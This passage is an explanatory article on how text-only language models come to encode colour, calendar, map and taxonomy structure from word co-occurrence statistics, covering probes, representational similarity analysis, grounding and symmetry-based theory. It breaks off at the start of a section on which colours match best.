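# What text-only language models learn about colour, space and the physical world

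## What text-only models are and what it means to recover structure

A text-only language model is a neural network trained only on text, such as books, web pages, program code and tables of numbers, with no images, sound recordings or sensor readings from robots. Even so, a good model will place orange between red and yellow when asked, and researchers have found traces of the colour spectrum, world geography and bodily experience in the numbers such models compute. They disagree about how much of the physical world's structure text alone conveys, and about what a system could do with it.

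The question matters because researchers have long disagreed about how to build a general intelligence. Some hold that it has to start with animal-like perception and action, with language added later. If text already contains most of the information the senses would supply, that order isn't necessary. Otherwise, text-only models will keep making some errors that more training text cannot fix.

### How a language model learns from text

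Developers first split text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "the ripe banana was bright", a well-trained model gives "yellow" a high probability and "purple" a very low one. Training compares this prediction with the token that came next in the real text, then adjusts the model's parameters (millions or billions of numbers) to make that token slightly more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens) over the whole body of text.

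A model trained this way learns about bananas only because doing so helps it predict words. Nothing in the training checks whether a sentence is true or what a banana looks like. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, points out that children do not learn this way, and so treats language models as possible models of adult understanding, not of how children acquire it. A few models in this literature, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a sentence instead of continuing it, but they too are trained only on text.

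A language model represents every token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A word's embedding is the vector the model looks up for it before taking any context into account. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so "crimson" lies close to "scarlet" and far from "Tuesday". Older systems such as FastText give each word only one static embedding, so "orange" has the same vector whether it means the fruit or the colour. A language model instead passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them based on the surrounding tokens. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called an activation. "Orange" has one activation in "an orange skirt" and another in "peel the orange".

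An experimenter who wants a model's vector for a colour therefore has to choose which sentences to put the word in, and the choice affects the results. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tried the bare word, sentences drawn at random from the web, and fixed frames such as "the skirt is red", which they repeated with every colour term so that only the colour differed. The bare word gave similarity results that varied widely from layer to layer. This is unsurprising, since colour words rarely appear alone in the text a model is trained on.

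### Probes and similarity tables

A linear probe is a regression that predicts some property of the world from a model's activations. For example, to test for geography, a researcher feeds a model the names of some cities, records an activation h for each, and looks for one set of weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is close to each city's latitude. The model's own weights don't change. If the predictions are accurate, the activations already held the latitudes in a simple form, because the probe computes only a weighted sum.

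The usual score is R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. A probe that gets every latitude right scores 1, one that does no better than always predicting the average latitude scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The score is meaningful only for held-out cities, which the researcher left out of the fitting. When each activation has more numbers than there are cities in the sample, a regression can fit every training city exactly even if the activations are pure noise.

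Held-out scores can also mislead, and Abdou and colleagues' colour probe is an example. They had 330 colour chips and the names that 51 speakers of American English gave to each. For each chip, they averaged the vectors of its names, weighted by how often people chose them, and trained a probe to predict the chip's position in CIELAB from that average. CIELAB is a colour space whose three axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow, and the distance between two colours in it tracks how different they look. Abdou and colleagues tested the probe on held-out chips and, as a control, repeated the procedure with the chips' positions shuffled at random. The probe did far better on the real positions, and they concluded that the vectors carry colour information.

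That inference looks too quick, because a held-out chip mostly has the same few names as its neighbours in the training set, and the proportions in which people used those names already indicate roughly where the chip lies. Even if each colour word had an arbitrary vector unrelated to its meaning, a linear probe could still recover the proportions, and from them the colour. A stricter test would hold out whole words, for example by fitting the probe on every colour word except "green" and then checking where it places green.

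Representational similarity analysis (RSA) involves no fitting. A researcher makes one table of how similar each pair of items is in the model and another of how similar the same pairs are in the world or in people's judgement, then correlates the two. The tables agree, for example, if red and orange are more alike than red and blue in both. Abdou and colleagues did this for 18 common colour words, which make 153 pairs, and scored the match with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when both tables put the pairs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. RSA avoids the problem with the chip probe because each word enters once, with its own vector.

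Probing and RSA can give different results for the same model without either being wrong. A probe can pick out three useful directions in a space of a thousand and ignore the rest. RSA, at least in this plain form, uses everything in the vectors, including information about a colour word's grammar and other senses. A model whose activations encode hue cleanly in a few directions can therefore score well with a probe and poorly on RSA.

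### Relational structure and anchoring

Grounding is a connection, made through perception or action, between a word or internal state and the thing it is about. In *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) argue that a text-only model can say that apples are red because "apple" often appears near "red", but that its "red" is linked only to other words, such as "sunrise", "wine" and "communist", and not to any experience. Philosophers and psychologists call this the symbol grounding problem. Friedrich and colleagues argue that it is just as serious for theories of the human mind that treat concepts as abstract symbols. In their account, a person represents an apple by partly re-creating the sight of its redness, its taste and the crunch of a bite. They report that the most widely accepted view today is a hybrid, in which people use sensory and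 abstract formats depending on the task.

Much of the dispute over whether words without grounding have meaning is about how to define "meaning", and Pavlick argues that the dispute remains open. Some critics of language models tie meaning to a speaker's intent to communicate. They include Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whose thought experiment involves an octopus eavesdropping on a telegraph cable. Others tie meaning to perception, bodily needs or goals. Conceptual role semantics, a rival position in philosophy, holds that a word's meaning is mostly its place in a web of inferences. On that view, a text-only model's words might really have meaning. People also learn much of what they know from others rather than from direct experience. Pavlick mentions her grandmother Jean, whose name refers to her even though almost no reader of the article has ever seen her.

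The distinction between relational structure and anchoring is narrower and easier to test experimentally. Relational structure is the pattern of similarities and distances among items. Anchoring links each point in that pattern to a particular thing or sensation in the world. A model may place orange between red and yellow, and navy close to blue, without anything tying the word "red" to the sight of red.

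A system could learn the distances between colours without learning which colour is which. In CIELAB, flipping the sign of the green–red coordinate for every colour, so that (L, a, b) becomes (L, −a, b), swaps the reds and greens but leaves every straight-line distance unchanged. A system that had learned only the distances, even perfectly, could not detect the swap. Real colour is less symmetrical than this, since the strongest yellows are light and the strongest blues are dark, and an asymmetrical shape fits onto itself in only one way. A detailed enough structure might therefore be enough to determine which colour is which, provided that there is a perceptual structure to match it against.

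Once a model has the structure, anchoring it takes only a few examples. Pavlick compares this to being lost in the woods, where someone who learns which way is north and which way is east can work out south and west. (On an abstract compass, knowing north alone would leave east and west interchangeable.) In a three-dimensional space such as CIELAB, four colours that do not all lie in one plane are enough to fix the position of every other colour, if the model has the distances between colours exactly right. No model does, so in practice anchoring takes more than four.

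A linear probe cannot show anchoring, however high its score, because the researcher does the anchoring by fitting the probe to the true latitudes or colour coordinates. A high R² on properly held-out items can show that the model had relational structure to anchor.

### Four claims of rising strength

Discussions of what language models have learned about the physical world often run together four claims:

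1. The information is in the text. Some regularity in writing reflects the structure, whether or not any model learns it.
2. The model encodes it. A researcher can recover the structure from the model's activations.
3. The model uses it. Changing the encoded structure changes the model's output in the matching way.
4. It suffices for competent action. A system that relies on it can find a door, stack boxes or pour a drink.

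Abdou and colleagues note that a model can capture the shape of colour space only if language reflects that shape and the model's design and training objective allow the model to learn it. A failure could therefore mean that the text lacks the information, because people seldom write down the obvious, or that the model is too small or the wrong kind. Success with simple counts of which words occur together is more informative in one respect, because it shows that the information is in the text without depending on how a large neural network might work.

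A probe can show that a model encodes a pattern, but not that the model uses it. The pattern may have no effect on what the model does, in which case Pavlick calls it epiphenomenal. Researchers can test for use by altering the model and checking whether its outputs change. Pavlick describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's weights so that Pierre Curie's field became medicine, and the model's predictions about his professional accomplishments changed to match. Correct answers are weaker evidence, because they show that the model uses something but not what it uses. The answer "orange", for example, could come from a remembered sentence about mixing paint or from an internal colour wheel.

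Acting competently also requires knowing the current state of particular objects. A model can learn from text that cups break when dropped, but no corpus records where the cup in front of it is now or how fast it is sliding. A text-trained model in a real kitchen therefore needs a camera or a person to describe the scene, and it makes sense to measure how much its knowledge from text contributes once it has that input.

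### Which models are text-only

A text-only model is one trained only on text, such as Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well, so its skill with colours or shapes proves little about what a model can learn from text, even in an experiment where every question is typed.

Most leading models of late 2026, like GPT-4, accept images as well as text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is one example, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Among strong models with open weights, which anyone can download, the clearest exception is the main GLM line from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes a model with 753 billion parameters that accepts only text. On its release in June, it led the open-weight models on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis,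 with 51 points to the runners-up's 44. Willison was surprised that it couldn't take images. In a Hacker News discussion, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model on Artificial Analysis*, he called this uncommon, since the OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini models all accept them.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, also takes in and produces only text. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made it purely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and that it roughly ties with another leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, on the same index. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists it under text generation. GLM-5.3-Flash, however, also accepts images, and its model card includes sample code for prompting it with a photograph and a question about what animal is on the candy.

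DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is moving the other way. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models* reported that the company's V4 models produced only text. DeepSeek offered vision in a separate experimental version, which suggests that the ordinary V4 models could not take images. In September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash with vision built in and began phasing out V4-Pro.

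A model that accepts only text may still have learned from images indirectly, since a developer can train it on captions written by a vision system or have a vision system grade its drawings. GLM-5.3 has a text-only interface, but it is uncertain whether it meets the stricter definition. Older models such as BERT and Llama-2 had less of this indirect exposure to images, but they are weak by current standards, so their failures may come from their size rather than a lack of sensory input. When a strong recent model succeeds, images may have contributed.

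Text also includes more than prose. Web pages are full of hex codes, six-digit labels that give the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so that #FF0000 is pure red. Gazetteers list the latitude and longitude of towns. A probe that finds a colour space or a map in a model may therefore be detecting what the model learned from tables of measurements as much as what it learned from the way people talk. Learning a hex code is not the same as seeing red, but screens and cameras represent colour with the same kind of numbers. A model that links "red" to #FF0000 needs only to be connected to such a device for the link to anchor the word to the physical colour.

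Drawing code is also text. SVG, a common format, describes a picture as a list of shapes with coordinates, and Willison uses it to test new models. Asked for a pelican riding a bicycle, GLM-5.2 wrote code for an animated bird with a good beak on a bicycle with spokes and turning wheels, although the feet did not stay on the pedals. Its opossum on an electric scooter was hardly recognisable. Willison has published the pelican prompt many times, so the pelican drawing may be better partly because the model was trained on similar examples.

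## Why word statistics carry the shape of colours, calendars and maps

Ordinary writing reflects the order of the months even when no sentence states it. People who write about January are more likely to mention February nearby than July, and over billions of words this creates a regular pattern in how often months appear together.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how this pattern becomes a shape inside a model. They use how often pairs of words appear near each other to explain why language models place the months on a circle and historical years along a curve, and why a linear probe can read the coordinates of places from the models' activations. Static embeddings, which are built only from these word-pair counts, show the same shapes.

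### Counting pairs of words

Karkada and colleagues cleaned a November 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, which left 2.72 billion words of text, and limited the vocabulary to the 25,000 most common words. They counted pairs of words that appeared within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight.

Let P_ij be the probability that a pair drawn from these counts consists of words i and j, and let P_i and P_j be the probabilities of the two words on their own. If words fell at random, the pair would have probability P_i P_j. The ratio

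y = P_ij / (P_i P_j)

is therefore 1 for words that meet exactly as often as chance, 3 for words that meet three times as often, and below 1 for words that tend to avoid each other. Its logarithm, log y, is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, a standard measure in linguistics since about 1990.

PMI has a practical flaw. Two words that never meet have y = 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Karkada and colleagues instead use a normalised co-occurrence matrix called M*, a table with one row and one column for every word:

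M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j) = 2(y − 1) / (y + 1)

Its entries always lie between −2 and 2, and an entry of 0 means the two words occur together as often as chance predicts. For pairs not too far from chance, the entry is almost the same as PMI. When y = 3, for example, M* is 1 and PMI is 1.10.

### From counts to vectors

Word2vec, a method from 2013 for making static embeddings, runs through a body of text, moves the vectors of words that appear together closer and pushes unrelated ones apart. Karkada had shown in earlier work that this comes to nearly the same thing as looking for vectors whose dot products match the table:

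w_i · w_j ≈ M*_ij

With 25,000 words and perhaps a thousand numbers for each, the match cannot be exact. The best approximation comes from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that changes only in scale when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue accounts for a lot of the table. One such eigenvector might give high numbers to winter words and low numbers to summer words. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one of the leading eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's size.

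The eigenvectors of M* therefore give the shape of the embeddings without any training. For most sets of words, finding these eigenvectors takes a computer, but for months and years a symmetry makes it possible to find them by hand.

### Why the patterns are waves

The symmetry is that co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two words lie on a hidden scale, such as the calendar, so April and June have the same entry in M* as October and December. Karkada and colleagues found that this holds well for months in Wikipedia, and that the entries fall roughly exponentially as the interval grows. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the symmetry on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average for each interval accounted for 87 per cent of the variation among pairs of months.

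Suppose twelve numbers, one for each month, rise and fall once over the year in a cosine wave that peaks in January. Multiplying this list by M* replaces each number with a weighted sum of all twelve, and the weights depend only on the distance between months. This can change the wave's height but cannot move its peak, because the weights are the same in both directions. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of M*. So is the sine wave, which has the same shape but peaks in April, and combining the two gives a yearly wave with its peak anywhere. The two waves share one eigenvalue, so they appear in the embeddings as a pair. Plotting each month's cosine coordinate against its sine coordinate gives a circle.

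Waves that rise and fall twice or three times a year are eigenvectors too. Where co-occurrence fades exponentially with distance, the theory gives their size as

a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where k is the wave's frequency and σ measures how slowly co-occurrence fades. Faster waves come out smaller, which is why the first two coordinates show a plain circle. The twice-yearly wave bends it into a saddle, a shape that researchers compare to a Pringles crisp. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also reports an undulation in the months' third dimension on top of the circle.

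Years do not form a loop, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. The first two waves trace an open curve, and later ones add ripples. For places, the waves run across a map. Places are unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues could not solve this case by hand. They computed it for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. The leading patterns varied slowly across the country, and embeddings trained on Wikipedia showed similar patterns.

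Waves also explain why a linear probe works. Latitude, or the date, increases in a straight line from one end of the scale to the other, and a linear probe can approximate that line with a weighted sum of waves. The slow waves supply most of the line, and each faster one makes the fit more accurate. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of a probe using r coordinates can shrink at least as fast as about 1/r on a line, or 1/√r on a map. They also fitted probes to the embeddings of 60 years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on 60 others. Adding coordinates helped at first, but when the number of coordinates reached the number of training years, the training error vanished and the test error rose sharply, because the probe could now fit noise.

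### A worked example with six colours

This example uses invented numbers. Six hue words form a ring that runs from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, then back to red. How often two of the words appear together depends only on the number of steps between them on the ring.

| Steps apart | Example | Ratio to chance, y | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red, red | 3 | 1.10 | 1 |
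| 1 | red, yellow | 5/3 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 2 | red, green | 3/5 | −0.51 | −0.5 |
| 3 | red, cyan | 1/3 | −1.10 | −1 |

The row of M* for red is 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, in order around the ring. The other rows are the same list, shifted around the ring.

Now try the wave that peaks at red as an eigenvector. Its six numbers are also 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. Multiplying them by the red row gives

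1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3

which is three times the wave's value at red. The other rows work out the same way, so the eigenvalue is 3. The wave a quarter-turn along, with the values 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87, also has eigenvalue 3. Every remaining eigenvalue is 0, so two coordinates per word reproduce the table exactly.

Red is at (1, 0), yellow at (0.5, 0.87), green at (−0.5, 0.87), cyan at (−1, 0), blue at (−0.5, −0.87) and magenta at (0.5, −0.87). These are the corners of a regular hexagon. The dot product of red and yellow is 0.5, as in the table. The computation produced this colour wheel from the counts alone, without any hue angles or wavelengths.

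The invented ratios make M* the cosine of the angle between two hues, so a single pair of waves is enough to reproduce it. Real tables are less regular, and exponential decay would add further, smaller waves.

### Which corner is red

If every label moves one step round the ring, so that "red" takes the place of "yellow", "yellow" that of "green", and so on, the distance between any two labels stays the same, so no entry of M* changes. The hexagon has six such rotations, counting the one that moves nothing, and six reflections, which also leave M* unchanged. A system given the hexagon and an unlabelled wheel of real colours could therefore match them in twelve equally good ways, only one of which would be correct.

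Storan and colleagues use the mathematical term torsor for a set of words like this, and explain it as "a group that has forgotten its identity element". Calling January month zero is a convention, and they prove that starting from another month doesn't change the embeddings. Something outside a perfectly symmetric structure therefore has to anchor it. For the hexagon, one example of red reduces the twelve options to two mirror images, and adding an example of yellow leaves one.

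A related puzzle in philosophy is called the inverted spectrum. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Both people would use the same colour names and agree about which colours look alike, so nothing they said would expose the difference. The hexagon's ambiguity is only about which colours in the world go with the word "red", whereas Locke's puzzle is about private experience, so a camera would not solve it. But both depend on symmetry, and a common reply to Locke is that human colour space is too asymmetrical for a swap to go unnoticed.

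Irregularities in real text also rule out some of the wrong matches. In Karkada and colleagues' embeddings, the curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. Shifting the years along this curve would be detectable, because the kinks would no longer line up. Words other than the months help too. If one shifts every month by six and swaps "ski" with "beach", much of the seasonal pattern of English survives, but "Christmas" has no good counterpart in June.

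An irregularity in the shape of the embeddings can help match them to the world only if it has a counterpart there. The war years stand out in history as well as in text. But "May" sits off the circle of months in the static embeddings because it is also a verb, and nothing in the month's weather corresponds to that. A system that tried to anchor the calendar by matching shapes alone would need a way to identify which irregularities to ignore.

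### Removing the month pairs

In the argument so far, the circle of months depends on the 144 entries of M* whose row and column are both months. Karkada and colleagues set those entries to 0, the value for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and left the rest of the 25,000 by 25,000 table unchanged. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and the dot products between months came close to the original values.

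They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months occur together. Deleting those sentences would remove more, because it would also lower some of the counts between months and other words. The edited table is still a strong test, and it shows that the circle does not need month pairs.

The embeddings recover the missing entries because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "hurricane". If each word had 25,000 coordinates, the embeddings could reproduce the zeros exactly. With 1,000, they can only capture patterns that many words share, including seasonal ones.

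Karkada and colleagues model it as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects many words at once. Let t be the time of year, and let each word i have its own season t_i. The chance of meeting the word at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is largest at 0 and falls off on both sides. Suppose also that two words have nothing to do with each other apart from the season. Averaging over the year then gives a co-occurrence that depends only on the gap between t_i and t_j. The symmetry that the theory first had to assume now follows from the hidden season. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the number of erased entries stays at 144, so in a large vocabulary the erasure hardly disturbs them.

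To test this, they built embeddings from a table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased. The months came out in the right order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the order was lost.

This result matters more for colour than for the calendar. Colour words often appear together for reasons unrelated to hue, as in "black and white" or the red, white and blue of a flag, so how often two of them appear together may be a poor guide to how close their hues are. "Red" and "orange" could still get similar vectors because both appear near words such as "sunset", "flame" and "rust". Karkada and colleagues tested time and place but not colour. For colour, they cite other researchers' reports of hue circles in language models and suggest that the same principles apply. They call such a circle a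 form of perceptual grounding, but in the terms used here it is relational structure, because nothing connects it to light.

### Chords, stars and family trees

Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts along a scale to any group of moves that leaves co-occurrence unchanged. They treated the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales as words and used two moves from music theory. Transposition shifts every chord up or down by the same interval, and inversion swaps major and minor chords. If these moves left co-occurrence exactly unchanged, some entries in the chord table would be equal. Averaging those entries preserved 82 per cent of the table's variation. In the leading plane, the chord positions predicted from the theory matched the real embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The chords are arranged in the circle of fifths, which musicians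 have drawn for centuries.

The night sky is a harder case, and closer to the physical world. If writers mention two stars together in proportion to how close they look from Earth, the moves are rotations of a sphere, and the embeddings of star names should lie on one. Storan and colleagues tried 24 astronomy books and kept the four whose word counts correlated significantly with true angles in the sky, a total of only 131,000 words. The embeddings placed 39 stars and constellations on the celestial sphere with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 when they shuffled the names. Choosing the books by a related measure made this result easier to get, as Storan and colleagues partly acknowledge. It shows only that some writing carries the shape of the sky. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, the correlation between word counts and angles was 0.01, largely because many of the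 names also have unrelated meanings.

The large language model Mistral Large 2 scored 0.92, much better than the books. In a simulation, Storan and colleagues estimated that 32 to 64 times as much star-guide text, or about 4 to 8 million words, would close the gap. A large training set could plausibly include that much. For some physical structure, the genre of the text may therefore matter more than the amount.

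Most knowledge of the physical world concerns kinds of things, which form something like a family tree rather than a line or a sphere, with owls under birds and birds under animals. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured the distance between nouns by counting links in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in such a tree. They found that co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with distance. They also prove that in an idealised tree with two branches at every fork, the first eigenvector tracks only how general a word is, and later ones split the tree from coarse to fine. In their example, one of these later eigenvectors separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

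Nava and Wyart then sampled many small trees of 15 words each from WordNet. The embeddings matched the predicted patterns much better than a baseline with shuffled labels did, and so did the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Like the hexagon, the idealised tree is ambiguous. Exchanging the whole plant branch with the animal branch changes no entry of the table, so one cannot tell from the splits alone which branch contains the living things that move.

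### From word vectors to language models

These proofs all concern static embeddings. A language model has many layers and learns from word order and context as well as pair counts, so whether it agrees with the theory has to be tested. Karkada and colleagues report good agreement in Gemma 2 2B, with some interference. The model splits numbers into digits, so 1735 and 1835 get similar activations for reasons unrelated to history. For the US states, they had to leave out the strongest pattern, which mostly separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from single-token ones.

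Context can also make the circle of months more accurate. When the prompt was only a month's name, "May" stayed off the circle in every layer. In the sentence "The month of the year is May", it moved back towards its place on the circle over successive layers.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a reason why pair counts matter so much in a full model. Attention is the part of a language model that passes information from one token to another. How much one word attends to another, averaged over a corpus, correlates strongly with how often the two occur together. This average attention alone predicts much of how a word's typical activation changes from layer to layer, and how the model develops early in training.

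*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) argues that the circle of weekdays is a set of seven separate positions rather than a continuous dial with a place for every moment of the week. Its experiment used short web excerpts that each ended in a weekday. The surrounding text mostly shifted all seven weekdays together instead of moving them around the ring. Once this shift was subtracted, the activations formed seven clusters with a scatter of 0.23 of the ring's radius, and the model made no systematic use of the gaps between them. This fits the theory, which predicts positions for the words but does not require anything between them. A ring of hue words could likewise have nothing that represents the shades in between.

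A model does not necessarily compute with the shape it represents. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in both the question and the answer on a circle, but it finds the month six months after August by ordinary base-10 addition rather than by turning the circle halfway round. It adds as if working out 8 + 6 = 14, then converts the sum back to a month in its late layers.

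### What true statements can teach

Pair counts ignore what sentences assert. "The cup is on the table" and "the table is on the cup" contain the same words, but people usually write the first, and a learner could use that fact to extract more than pair counts provide. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner with unlimited data could get from such clues.

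Merrill and colleagues start from a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, who also proposed the octopus argument, about learning what programs do by reading code without running it. One reply is that code contains tests. A programmer who writes "x = 3; assert x == 3" expects the test to pass, so a reader of enough tests could work out what "=" does. Merrill and colleagues model such tests as an oracle, an idealised source that always correctly answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. In ordinary language, a sentence like "this cat is the cat that Mary owns" similarly equates two expressions.

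The learner may ask the oracle a finite number of questions, and must then produce a representation of each expression. A second program, with no access to the oracle, compares two representations to decide whether the expressions are equal in a given context. The learner emulates the language if the second program can always do this correctly. This criterion covers only the relations between expressions, so a learner could meet it by giving "4" and "2+2" the same representation, even if nothing connected that representation to four apples.

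The first theorem is that emulation is possible for any strongly transparent language, where an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and queries the oracle about each until it finds one equal to the expression. It then uses that string's position in the order to represent the expression. The first match for both "2+2" and "4" is "4", so they get the same number.

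The second theorem covers languages in which values depend on context. For this case, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that no learner can always represent correctly. Each language is a version of Python with a secret number M, which may be infinite. A program defines a function that checks whether n is smaller than M, and different programs use different values of n. If M is infinite, the function always returns True. Suppose the learner tests values of n up to 1,000 and gets True each time. It would get the same answers if M were 1,001, but the function would then return False for every n from 1,001 on. However many values the learner tests before it stops, some finite M fits all the answers, so the learner can't distinguish that language from the one with infinite M and can't represent both correctly.

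The theorem is sound, but it shows less about the lack of senses than the paper's title suggests. Running the program would not help the learner either, because each run reveals only whether one n is smaller than M, which the learner can already get from the oracle. No finite set of observations, from text or sight, can show that a number is infinite. Merrill and colleagues also allow no errors across infinitely many contexts. They note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, and the number of questions needed grows only as the logarithm of that limit.

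In other respects, their setting makes learning from text easier than it is in practice. The oracle never lies and answers any question, whereas real writers make mistakes and leave obvious things out. Meaning depends only on the surrounding words, which rules out phrases like "that one over there", whose reference changes with the scene. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder for these reasons, but say they prove nothing about it.

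A follow-up, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), found that existing language models could emulate the meaning of artificial languages. It also proves that natural language is not transparent, because of referential opacity, where replacing one name for a thing with another can make a true sentence false. "The morning star" and "the evening star" are both Venus, yet someone can believe that the morning star is a planet and doubt that the evening star is. The first theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover natural language. This does not prove that natural language cannot be emulated, because some languages that are not transparent can be, such as the secret-number language when M is known in advance.

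## Colour structure inside language models

Karkada and colleagues tested their theory of word counts on calendars and maps. Colour allows a different kind of test, because vision scientists have measured how similar colours look to people. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues made the first detailed comparison between these measurements and pretrained language models, and found a real but modest match. Later researchers found hues arranged in rings inside larger models, and some evidence that one of these models uses its ring to choose colour words.

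### Eighteen colour words

This experiment used the 330 colour chips of the Munsell chart, a standard set of samples. The 51 speakers could name each chip with any single word they liked, and they produced 122 different names. Some, such as "puke" and "seafoam", were rare, so Abdou and colleagues kept only the 18 most common. These include everyday words such as "red", "blue" and "brown", and less common ones such as "maroon", "lavender" and "aqua". Each word's position in CIELAB was the average position of the chips given that name.

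The vectors for these words came from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which learns by spotting which words in a sentence another network has replaced. For comparison, Abdou and colleagues used two simpler sources, both built from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. One was FastText, and the other was a list of each colour word's PMI with every other word in the vocabulary, counting only words within one, two or three places of the colour word.

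For the RSA, they converted the distance d between two colours into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−0.001 d²)

Colours 10 units apart have a similarity score of 0.90, and colours 60 units apart score 0.03. The formula comes from psychology and assumes that beyond a certain distance two colours just look different. It does not affect the result here, because Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the pairs.

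Ignoring ties, τ is the share of comparisons on which two tables agree minus the share on which they disagree. One comparison, for example, is whether red and orange are more alike than blue and brown. A τ of 0.24 means the word vectors and human colour space agree on 62 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for guessing.

The second measure, selectivity, is based on the probe that predicts a chip's CIELAB position from the average vector of its names. It is the share of variation the probe explains on held-out chips, minus the share it explains after the chips' positions are randomly shuffled. The table gives the best layer's score on each measure. The language models read the colour words in fixed sentence frames.

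| Source of the vectors | τ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, three-word window | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| FastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT-mini (4 layers) | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| BERT-base (12 layers) | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| BERT-large (24 layers) | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The match is unlikely to be an accident. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours' positions, no significant correlation remained. Bigger versions of BERT also mostly had higher τ than smaller ones.

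They also conclude that large-scale pretraining encodes colour space "markedly better" than simple word statistics. The pretrained models did beat plain counts, but FastText did about as well as the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA. Averaged over all layers, τ was 0.19 for BERT and 0.16 for ELECTRA, both below FastText. RoBERTa's best layer had the highest τ of all, 0.33, when the model was given the colour word alone, but in that condition the models' average over layers was close to zero. A single high score is weak evidence when the test uses 18 words and the best result is picked from dozens of layers.

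The agreement was also coarse. In both BERT and CIELAB, the words closest to "violet" include "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and the furthest include "olive", "black" and "gray". The order of the words within such clusters did not match consistently, so BERT's vectors capture only rough families of colours.

### Why the probe scores are all alike

BERT-mini's τ is not significantly different from zero, yet its selectivity is slightly higher than FastText's. Selectivity hardly varies because of the weakness in the chip probe described earlier. The names that people gave a chip already indicate its colour, so an ordinary regression would almost certainly make the same predictions even if the 18 word vectors were random.

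Abdou and colleagues penalised large weights in their regression, which allows scores to differ between models for reasons that may have nothing to do with colour. Shuffling the chips' positions doesn't reveal this problem, because it destroys the link between names and colours along with everything else. Giving each colour word a random vector would be a better control. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which repeats the comparison with 20 colour words, leaves out the regression on the grounds that it distorts distances and easily overfits such a small sample. The τ scores are therefore the better evidence from the 2021 experiment.

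### Which colours match best

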